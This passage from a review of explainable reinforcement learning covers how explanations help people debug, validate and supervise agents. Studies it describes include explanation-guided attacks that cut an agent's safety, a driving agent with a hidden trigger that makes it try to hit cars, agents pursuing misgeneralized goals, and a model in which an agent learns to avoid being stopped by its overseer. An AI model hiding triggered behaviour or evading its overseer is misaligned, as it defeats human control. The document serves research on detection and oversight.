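Reward decomposition also misses anything that isn't part of the reward. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues point out in *xSRL* that designers often express safety as a constraint separate from the reward. They take a finished policy and train two additional networks, one to predict its future reward and the other its future safety violations. A state counts as safety-critical if the predicted risk of an action the policy chooses there exceeds a threshold. Attacks guided by these explanations reduced an agent's safety by about 72 per cent at an attack rate of 50 per cent. The researchers then made the agent considerably safer, without retraining it, by adding a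 safety shield and a separate safe policy. This repair is useful, but it limits the effects of the fault without removing its cause.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the agent's input, brightest where the input most influenced the output. One method blurs a small region of the image, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the image. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) combines such maps with reward decomposition, so that each type of reward has its own map.

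Researchers have often read saliency maps as direct evidence of what an agent bases its decisions on. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps can light up around it. This suggests, as is popularly claimed, that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen, with the tunnel becoming less salient on the left and more salient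 on the right.

The researchers ran another test on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. They changed the display in four ways, such as freezing the score or showing random numbers. The changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. The score therefore did influence the agent, as the maps suggested, but the maps couldn't show how the agent used it or whether its play was about to get worse.

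Part of the problem is how the maps are made. Blurring a region produces an image that the game could never display, and the network's response to such an image may mean little. A developer also cares about things like tunnels and enemies, and changing some pixels does not necessarily change any of these.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but cannot by themselves establish causes. They suggest using a map to form a hypothesis that names the objects involved, what the agent has learned about them and the behaviour that results. The developer can then change the game itself and check whether the agent behaves as predicted. Their experiments are enough to show that a developer shouldn't base a repair on a map alone, though they covered only two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show how often the maps mislead.

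### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is the current state changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for generating such states for Atari games. One network compresses the game image into a code and is trained to leave out information that would predict the agent's action. A second network redraws the image from this code and the agent's action probabilities. To produce a counterfactual, the method alters the agent's internal representation until the alternative action becomes more likely, then gives the new probabilities to the second network. The parts of the image that change should be the ones that matter for the agent's choice.

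Olson and colleagues tested whether this helps people find a flaw. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which the player's ship shoots at descending aliens. They masked the ship in one agent's input so that the agent couldn't see where its ship was. The agents had almost the same average score, and people couldn't identify the flawed one by watching them play.

Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they studied ten explanations for each agent and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a tally of their notes, they answered the questions again.

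Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual states. The other half saw real frames, chosen from 25 million as the closest match in which the agent had acted differently.

| Explanation | Found the flawed agent, before | After | Named the flaw, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states (30 people) | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Real frames (30 people) | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

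The improvement with generated states is large, especially for naming the flaw, where guessing would succeed about one time in eight. The fall from 63 to 47 per cent could be due to chance, but the real frames clearly didn't help much, although they were completely faithful to the game. Many differed from the original in too many ways, and one concealed the flaw because the ship had moved. The ship never moved in the generated states for the flawed agent. These pictures were less realistic, and small objects such as bullets sometimes disappeared, but they changed fewer irrelevant details.

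The study probably overstates how much a developer would gain from the explanations. Participants knew that one agent was malfunctioning, and they chose the flaw from a list of four. No group answered twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the tally, which several participants found helpful. The researchers also adjusted a training setting for the flawed agent so that its counterfactual states would show visible changes. A developer who doesn't yet know which agent is flawed couldn't do that.

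Later methods have tried to produce better counterfactual states. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports a user study in which its counterfactual states helped people understand agents' strategies, though the study also exposed remaining deficiencies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares a version of that method with three that search for states the agent could reach. The agent moved bicycles between stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. A state was plausible if, for example, no station held more bicycles than it had room for.

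All the states found by searching were plausible, compared with 82 per cent of the generated ones. Searching took an average of 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, whereas the generative method took less than a millisecond after about 16 hours of preparation. A developer can generally wait three minutes, so searching seems better for debugging. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether any of the explanations helped people find a fault.

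### Showing what the agent expected

Counterfactual states can also help when the fault lies in the environment. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the action a person thinks the agent should have taken. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The method adds a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from a state and the action that led to it. The forward model predicts the result of the preferred action. The reverse model then generates the earlier state from which, by the model's estimate, that action would have produced that result, and the person compares it with the state the agent was actually in.

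The researchers trained agents to make coffee from fictional recipes in a simulated kitchen, then tampered with the kitchen. Seventy people watched videos of the failures and looked at four snapshots from each. A randomly chosen 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a picture of what the agent had expected. To answer what caused a failure, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

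| What the researchers changed | Correct with expected states | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The comparison is more convincing than a before-and-after test because the group without explanations did the same tasks. The explanations also did not slow participants down, as both groups averaged a little over three and a half minutes per task.

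The task suited this kind of explanation unusually well, however. The researchers trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that any later change would disrupt its behavior. The expected state was therefore close to a picture of the kitchen before the tampering, and participants could look for the difference. For an agent trained in more varied surroundings, the expected state might be less definite. The picture also wouldn't reveal a wrong discount factor or reward. A developer using the method should run the policy on the generated state to check that the agent would choose the preferred action there.

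Singh and colleagues intended their work for people who cannot retrain an agent but can put a missing object back. They didn't test whether participants could get the agent working again, and participants in the Space Invaders study didn't have to repair anything either.

### Judging explanations by the repair

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that would score explanation methods by how well they help someone fix a broken agent. By contrast, the debugging tasks that Gyevnar and Towers suggested mostly involve predicting what the agent will do.

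The researchers would inject a known fault into the training code or the environment. A language-model coding agent, such as Claude Opus 4.8, would receive the faulty agent, its source code and one explanation method, with papers and instructions for using it. The coding agent could run the method repeatedly, test its own ideas, retrain the faulty agent and submit a repair. Using a language model makes the test much cheaper and faster than recruiting human developers.

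A separate, locked copy of the environment would then measure the repaired agent's performance. This matters particularly when the fault is in the reward function, because an agent can score well on a faulty reward while doing the wrong thing. The repair score is

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where P is performance and the clean agent is one trained without the fault. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. If the broken agent scores 20 points, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair score is 60 / 80 = 0.75.

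A capable coder might have achieved much of this without any explanation, so the design includes a no-method baseline, in which the coder has the same access but no explanation method. If that coder raises the agent to 60 points, the repair score is 0.5, and the explanation method gets credit only for the remaining 0.25. The design also includes a "cheat oracle", a coder who receives a plain description of the fault. If even this coder cannot fully repair the agent, the remaining difficulty is probably in engineering the repair, not in diagnosing the fault.

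Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs significantly worse for at least one fault, by reporting a real symptom that isn't the cause. Cutting scores off at 0 would make such a harmful explanation look merely useless, so they would also report scores without the cut-off. They would repeat each combination of method and fault at least six times, because reinforcement learning results vary considerably between runs.

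The choice of faults may be the design's main weakness. Some are single numbers in the code, and a good coder might notice a discount factor of 0.3 without running the agent. The baseline would then be close to 1, and explanations could add almost nothing. Changed weather or a drifting sensor should be a better test. The researchers also acknowledge that their invented faults differ from those in deployed systems, which include errors in data pipelines and mismatches between software versions.

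The language model may also recognise a textbook fault from its training data instead of diagnosing it. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues raise the same question in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* about language models that explain agents' failures. Rachum and colleagues propose testing whether the coder can name a fault from a description alone, and adding unfamiliar combinations of faults. An explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, who might get more from a picture than from a table of numbers. Rachum and colleagues also suggest comparing the coder's verdicts with those of about 12 people who have software experience.

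They published EvalXRL as a design, with a pilot to follow in a later paper. No pilot results had appeared by early December 2026.

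## Checking an agent before deployment

A developer debugging an agent has already seen it fail, but the person approving it for release usually hasn't, because the developer will have repaired every known failure. How the agent behaves in situations nobody has observed remains unknown. The aviation agency's scheme gives developers and certifiers the same kind of explanation, but a detailed account of one decision is of little use to a certifier who doesn't know which decision to examine.

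An explanation used to validate an agent has to cover the range of situations the agent will meet, including rare ones. It also has to show what goal the agent is pursuing, because agents with different goals may behave identically until conditions change.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a wide variety of levels (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. In training, moving right had earned as much as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

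Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. Getting stuck or running into enemies would instead have been a failure of capability. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about situations much worse than the accidents that incompetence can cause.

The formal definition compares two hypotheses about a recorded trajectory, τ. Either the agent was pursuing some reward function R, or it was following a policy with no goal at all. The probability of the trajectory under the first hypothesis is

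p_agent(τ) = the sum of p(τ | R) × p(R) over all candidate reward functions R

where p(R) is the probability given to each reward function beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent(τ) is, on average, higher than the probability under the second hypothesis. The same quantities can be used to rank the candidate goals. The researchers calculated them in a small grid world. For the video games, they proposed a plausible goal and compared it with the agent's behaviour.

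| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end of the level |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Goal always a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
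| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

Collecting keys brought no reward in itself, but keys had been scarce in training and every one had been useful. In the maze with coloured objects, choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training was consistent with either.

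A good score doesn't rule out such a failure if the test levels come from the same source as the training levels. An agent that has learned to run right will get the coin on thousands of new levels, as long as the coin is always on the right.

Explanations of single decisions don't help much either. Suppose a validator asks why the agent jumped over an obstacle on a training level. The answer "jumping had the highest Q-value" is true whether the agent is heading for the coin or the end of the level. Reward decomposition adds nothing, because the coin is the only source of reward. A saliency map that highlighted the coin wouldn't show how the agent used the coin.

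An explanation based on an agent's value estimates may even misdescribe the goal behind its actions. The agents in these experiments had an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, the actor had learned to go in a direction, while the critic had learned to value a location.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents in grid worlds still learned wrong goals under domain randomisation, a standard method that randomly varies the training environment. Methods that focus on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result were more robust but not perfect. A validator therefore cannot assume that varied training has produced the right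 goal.

### Whether people can identify the goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out the kind of goal test that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed. They used the game Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing an energy pill. They trained a separate agent for each of four goals:

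- Eat dots, with 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts, with 1 point for each.
- Survive, with half a point for every time step alive.
- Lose a life, with half a point deducted for every time step alive.

One hundred people each answered 16 questions, four on each of four explanation methods. For each question, they saw a situation and an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the list, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They also said how confident they were in each answer and later rated how well they had understood each method.

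| Method | What participants saw | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of what the agent did from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | A description and chart of the rewards expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | The next action in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
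| SARFA | A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The two methods that describe the future did better than the two that describe the next action. This makes sense because a goal concerns what the agent accumulates over many steps, and several goals can lead to the same move. An agent might turn left to reach a dot, to reach a pill, or to get away from a ghost. A video of what happens next makes it easier to tell these goals apart.

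Information about the future was not enough by itself, though. With expected rewards, participants identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, but were close to guessing on the other three agents. The explanation was easy to interpret for the first agent because only its expected rewards were negative. To distinguish the others, participants had to connect the size and timing of the rewards with each reward function. Some of the video's advantage may therefore come from being easy to follow. The study cannot separate this from the advantage of showing the future because no other method used video.

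Participants did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. Their accuracy with it ranged from 40.5 per cent for eating dots to 69.3 per cent for eating pills and ghosts. They often confused these two goals, whose strategies overlap. With descriptions of the next action, participants correctly identified the surviving agent's goal 46.5 per cent of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this method, so a general preference for that answer probably helped. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a given goal may differ from those that matter to a neural network.

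Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and their ratings of ease and understanding were unrelated to it. They felt that they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but they were right only about half as often as with the videos. When they were very confident about an answer based on the next action, they did slightly worse than guessing, though there were only 48 such answers. With the video, accuracy generally increased with confidence. If a company had asked reviewers like these how well they understood an agent, they would have rated a nearly useless explanation about as highly as the best one.

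Even 53 per cent would be a weak basis for approving an agent. Specialists might do better, because some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, but a validator's task is harder. The participants chose from a list that contained the right answer, whereas a validator might never think of "move right" as a possible goal for a coin collector. The study also treats the reward function used in training as the agent's true goal, an assumption that fails in goal misgeneralization.

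### Choosing which behaviour to show

A validator could watch hours of recordings instead, but most of them would be uneventful. A policy summary is a short selection of clips that is meant to convey how an agent behaves overall. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips according to how much depends on the agent's choice. They define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

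where a ranges over the available actions. The can-collecting robot from earlier might have the following values, most of them invented.

| Situation | Search | Wait | Recharge | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low charge, cans in view | −0.08 | 0.40 | 3.42 | 3.50 |
| Full charge, many cans | 5.20 | 2.60 | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| Half charge, few cans | 2.90 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Full charge, beside an open stairwell | 4.10 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 0.30 |

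A summary with room for two clips would show the robot making sensible decisions to recharge when its battery is low and to search when there are plenty of cans. It would omit the stairwell, where searching might send the robot down the stairs. If the robot trained on a single floor without stairs, its Q-values don't reflect this danger, so the most serious failure ranks last.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps the most important states it finds, each in a clip that includes the steps before and after. In the experiments, each summary contained five 40-step clips. Because the five most important states may be very similar, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

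Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for different lengths of time, giving average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them. They picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, and much more often than with clips from the beginning of a run. The early clips were particularly misleading about the best agent, possibly because it took risks at the start that looked like bad play. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the diverse variant of HIGHLIGHTS helped people more than the original did with the hardest choice, between the two weaker agents.

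In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly outperformed random clips in only one of the three comparisons, and in that comparison participants were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. Amir and Amir suspect that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, adapted the method to agents with neural networks. Their version of the game had nine actions. Some were almost interchangeable, and the agents had hardly tried others. The lowest Q-value therefore meant little, so the researchers subtracted the second-highest from the highest instead. In a study with 133 people, those who saw important moments chose the better agent in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average, against 1.63 for those who saw random moments. The people who saw important moments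 were also better at recognising the agents' goals, such as power pills. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference. For these tasks, the choice of situations mattered more than extra detail about each one.

Choosing the better of two agents is easier than deciding whether either is good enough. The selection of states depends on the agent's own Q-values, and Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. A CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right might likewise assign little importance to a coin in an unusual place. No selection rule could include that situation if the simulations never put a coin there.

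A summary also doesn't show how often anything happens. If a music service played one song too often, the summary would probably never show it, because little depends on any single choice of song.

Other selection rules have different gaps. Sequeira and Gervasio's *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compares 11 kinds of summary using three agents that play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs to reach a lily pad. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it was too cautious on the road. The third, which stood to lose 10,000 points for drowning and gain only 5,000 for reaching a lily pad, never crossed the river.

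Eighty-two people watched the clips, believing the players were human, and the researchers analysed the answers of 77. Participants judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice and how capable it was. No kind of summary gave an accurate picture of all three agents. When people saw only the least favourable moments, they tended to think all the agents were about equally bad. A mixture of very common and very rare situations worked well overall. A single clip that followed the agent from a difficult situation to a favourable one also worked well, at least for judging which agent was better. A summary with one clip of every type led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence, perhaps because the variety confused people.

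The summaries made the frog that avoided water seem to need practice everywhere, when its main problem was getting onto the logs. The researchers' scoring also missed this problem. It measured the need for practice by counting deaths in each part of the game, and this frog never died in the river because it never went in. A participant who correctly said that the frog needed practice on the river would therefore have been scored as less accurate. Since an agent will not fail at a part of its job that it avoids, a validator who relies on failure counts could miss the same kind of problem.

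### Letting people ask for behaviour

A validator who suspects a particular weakness may prefer to search for it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets users describe the behaviour they want to see by choosing from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For an agent that drives on a motorway, a user could ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, is at some point no longer behind a car, and ends in lane 4. The system translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and searches a library of recorded behaviour for matches.

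The researchers first tested whether people without training in logic could use the system. They recruited 40 participants online and excluded two who finished unusually fast. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants matched queries with clips and written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent answered correctly. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip.

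In the next study, 13 graduate students looked for the hidden trigger of a fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car in a particular position beside it, then began trying to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five used a HIGHLIGHTS summary of 40 clips that they could only move through in order. After practising on a different agent, everyone watched two examples of the fault and suggested possible triggers, which they then tested with their system.

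| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score at first (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score (out of 3) | 1.88 | 1.4 |

The students with the non-interactive summary thus made better initial guesses. They based these on the kinds of trigger they had seen during practice, while some ASQ-IT users considered other possibilities, such as speed. The systems may have caused this difference, but with so few people it may also have been chance.

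The students with the summary then struggled to test their ideas, because they couldn't request the clips they needed. Three of the five rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general answer that was only partly right. ASQ-IT users could ask for the suspected trigger with and without one of its conditions and compare the results. Six of the eight revised their first ideas, and four of those six improved their scores.

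The groups were too small for statistical analysis, and the paper's first author sat with every participant. The task was also closer to debugging than to validation, since the students knew the agent had a fault and had seen what it looked like. A validator has to think of the right question without such help. *Summarizing agent strategies* therefore argues for summaries, which show a range of situations without requiring users to specify many queries. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with a summary and then using queries to explore specific behaviour, which seems sensible given their results.

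Queries also limit what a user can find out. An expert chooses the menu options in advance, and several participants in the first study wanted to ask about speed and distance, which were not on the menus. The system can only find events that are already in its library, so a search for collisions may return nothing either because the agent is safe or because the simulations never produced a situation in which it crashes.

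### Proving that a policy is safe

Clips can reveal a failure, but no number of them can prove that there are none. For some simple policies, a computer can provide such a proof. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, a method that copies a neural-network policy into a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, that ends in an action. VIPER works as follows:

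1. It runs the neural network and records the states it encounters and the actions it chooses.
2. It trains a tree on these examples, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. It runs the tree, records the states that the tree encounters, and adds them to the examples with the action the network would have chosen in each.
4. It repeats the training and running many times, then keeps the tree that performs best.

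Running the tree can add examples of states that the network never visits. The weight of a state is the value of following the network from there minus the lowest Q-value in that state. If the network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, this weight is the same as importance in HIGHLIGHTS. The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for an older method that treats all errors alike. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

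Bastani and colleagues gave a full proof for a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle at the bottom must not miss it. The ball moves in straight lines and each branch of the tree is a set of simple inequalities, so they could write the whole game as a logical formula. They wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on, so the paddle never misses. They then used a program called a solver to search for any starting position that would break the rule.

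Both the neural network and a tree with 31 nodes had achieved the maximum score, averaged over 50 games. The solver nevertheless found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could lose, because the paddle moved back and forth and might miss the ball. The researchers could fix this by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region, or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

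The proof covers the repaired tree, or the original tree with the longer paddle. It applies to the simplified game, for balls that start in the upper half of the screen and within a set range of speeds. It does not cover the neural network. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network did not have the flaw they found in the tree, but that they could not tell whether it had others. A company that wanted to benefit from the proof would therefore have to release the tree rather than the network.

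This is a reasonable choice when the tree performs as well as the network, as it did in both versions of Pong. In a harder task with a simulated running robot, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. The researchers did not report a proof for this tree, and their other proofs were more limited. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they used an approximation of the physics to prove that the pole would stay up for the first ten time steps. They had no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so they could only calculate, for five situations, how much the input could change before the tree chose a different action.

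A person also has to decide what to prove. The only goal in the simplified Pong game is to never lose, but most tasks are harder to reduce to one condition. A proof that a CoinRun agent never touches an enemy could be correct even if the agent ran past every coin.

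## Deciding when to rely on an agent and when to take over

Checks before release never find every failure, so many agents work under a supervisor who can take control. A driver may have to take the wheel of an automated car, and a factory operator may have to free a stuck robot. The supervisor needs to know where the agent is competent, where it is likely to fail, how sure it is and how much time remains to act. An accurate explanation of the agent's last action may contain none of this information.

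### Appropriate reliance

A supervisor relies on an agent appropriately by trusting it when it is right and intervening when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure this in people who receive AI advice. It calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. People can do well with an accurate system by accepting everything it proposes, but this isn't appropriate reliance, because they aren't distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

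An explanation that raises a supervisor's trust in an agent across the board can make the supervisor less likely to override the agent when it is right, but more likely to rely on it when it is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, of which 75 are right. A supervisor who becomes more trusting might accept more of the 75 right decisions, but also more of the 25 wrong ones.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
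|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 60 of 75 | 66 of 75 |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 10 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Good outcomes | 70 | 74 |

The supervisor has more good outcomes but catches fewer mistakes. If a needless override loses 1 point and an uncaught mistake loses 10, the total loss rises from 165 points to 179.

Experiments have produced a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right, which improved their accuracy because most of the advice was right. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so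 that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people in which a language model's neutral explanations made people follow its predictions more often without making their decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, which could be a serious problem for a supervisor with seconds to act. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy was 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after they also saw an explanation, but their confidence rose. The Ms. Pacman players' goals had also led to confident wrong answers.

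These three experiments concerned single pieces of advice, so the effect may be larger or smaller for someone supervising an agent as it acts. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) provides contrary evidence from people working with a robot that checked locations for threats. When the robot had a faulty camera, better explanations were associated with better decisions. Some of the explanations reported what individual sensors had detected, which may have helped people judge when to doubt the robot. An argument for whatever the agent has chosen does not help with this, because it can sound just as convincing when the agent is wrong.

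### Critical states

Nobody can study what an agent would do in every state, but in most states the choice of action hardly affects the outcome. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, suggest showing people the exceptions. A state s is critical if the best action is much better than the average action:

highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. The can-collecting robot's Q-values on low charge were −0.08, 0.40 and 3.42. Their average is 1.25, so the difference is 2.17, and the state is critical if t is 1. HIGHLIGHTS, the method for choosing clips, compares the best action with the worst instead. The two measures diverge when only one action is bad. If nine actions are worth 5 points and a tenth is worth −5, the best is 10 points above the worst but only 1 above the average, and almost any choice would do.

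A supervisor compares the agent's critical states with the states they consider critical themselves. If an automated car's critical states include red lights but no pedestrians outside marked crossings, the supervisor can leave red lights to the car while staying ready to brake for those pedestrians.

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to errors in a list of critical states, using Pong and 72 participants. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states, one correct and four with different errors. A sixth group learned only that the agent won 95 per cent of the time. Everyone then said whether they would take control in each of six situations. Seeing the agent choose a wrong action greatly reduced people's trust. A missing critical state hardly affected their ratings, although a supervisor should be ready to take over in such states. Almost half of the people who had seen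 only correct behaviour would still have taken control needlessly in a critical situation like one the agent had handled well.

The main study used two trained driving policies and 60 people. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps. The weaker one crashed about once every 640 and also failed in a few simple traffic situations. Participants saw ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute drive, or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one. They were also less inclined than the other participants to take control from either policy. The statistical test pooled seven traffic situations, so it is good evidence that people could tell the policies apart, but not that they would have taken over at the right moments.

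As with HIGHLIGHTS, the selection depends on the agent's own Q-values, so it would miss the robot's open stairwell, where the difference is only 0.17. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) raises a similar doubt about critical states when conditions change, and proposes showing how the agent behaves from many different starting points.

### How much time remains

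A large difference in Q-values shows that the choice of action matters, but not how many mistakes the agent can make before it loses too much reward. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a safety margin. They calculate how much reward the agent would lose, on average, if it took n random actions and then returned to its policy. The safety margin is the largest n for which this loss stays within a limit set by the user.

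Calculating this directly takes many simulations, which is too slow during operation. The researchers therefore run the simulations beforehand and record how the losses relate to a measure that is quick to compute, such as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. During operation, the system computes that measure and looks up a margin that should hold about 95 per cent of the time.

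In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, 47 per cent of one agent's losses occurred in the 5 per cent of moments with the smallest margins. A supervisor who watched only those moments could in principle prevent almost half of the losses, if they reacted in time. But the margin is measured in the agent's steps, so if the agent acts ten times a second, a margin of 16 steps gives the supervisor 1.6 seconds to react.

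A small margin also doesn't mean the agent is about to make a mistake. A good Pong agent is in a critical state whenever the ball reaches its paddle, but it nearly always hits the ball. A supervisor who took over every time would mostly interrupt competent play.

### Explaining an agent to a "human terminator"

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, look for explanations that help people choose when to intervene. They adapt a model from *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), in which an observer becomes more inclined to stop an agent as its bad behaviour accumulates, and the agent learns to avoid being stopped. In their version, the agent's policy is fixed and the person learns instead. At every step, the person sees the state and may take over for h steps, with a penalty of c. A computer that knew both the agent's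 policy and the person's could work out the best moments to take over, but the person doesn't know the agent's policy.

The explanation is a briefing made up of a few recorded trajectories. Menkes and colleagues propose three ways to score a possible selection:

- **Uncertainty.** Several networks learn to estimate the agent's Q-values from the selection alone. The score compares how much they disagree with how much networks trained on all the recordings disagree. Lower is better.
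- **Q-value error.** The score is the average squared difference between the estimates of these two groups of networks. Lower is again better.
- **Predictability.** A simple model learns to imitate the agent from the selection. The score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actual actions in other recordings. Higher is better.

There are too many possible selections to score them all. A genetic algorithm starts with random ones, keeps some of the best, combines trajectories from good selections, adds new ones, and repeats.

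Menkes and colleagues argue that a briefing should concentrate on behaviour that matters for takeovers. A car that changes lanes pointlessly on an empty road is driving imperfectly, but nobody needs to take over. The predictability score, however, gives a pointless lane change as much weight as a failure to brake. None of the three scores includes the cost or length of a takeover.

In a pilot study, people tried to recognise the agent from its briefing. They focused so much on collisions that they tended to overlook its speed and lane changes.

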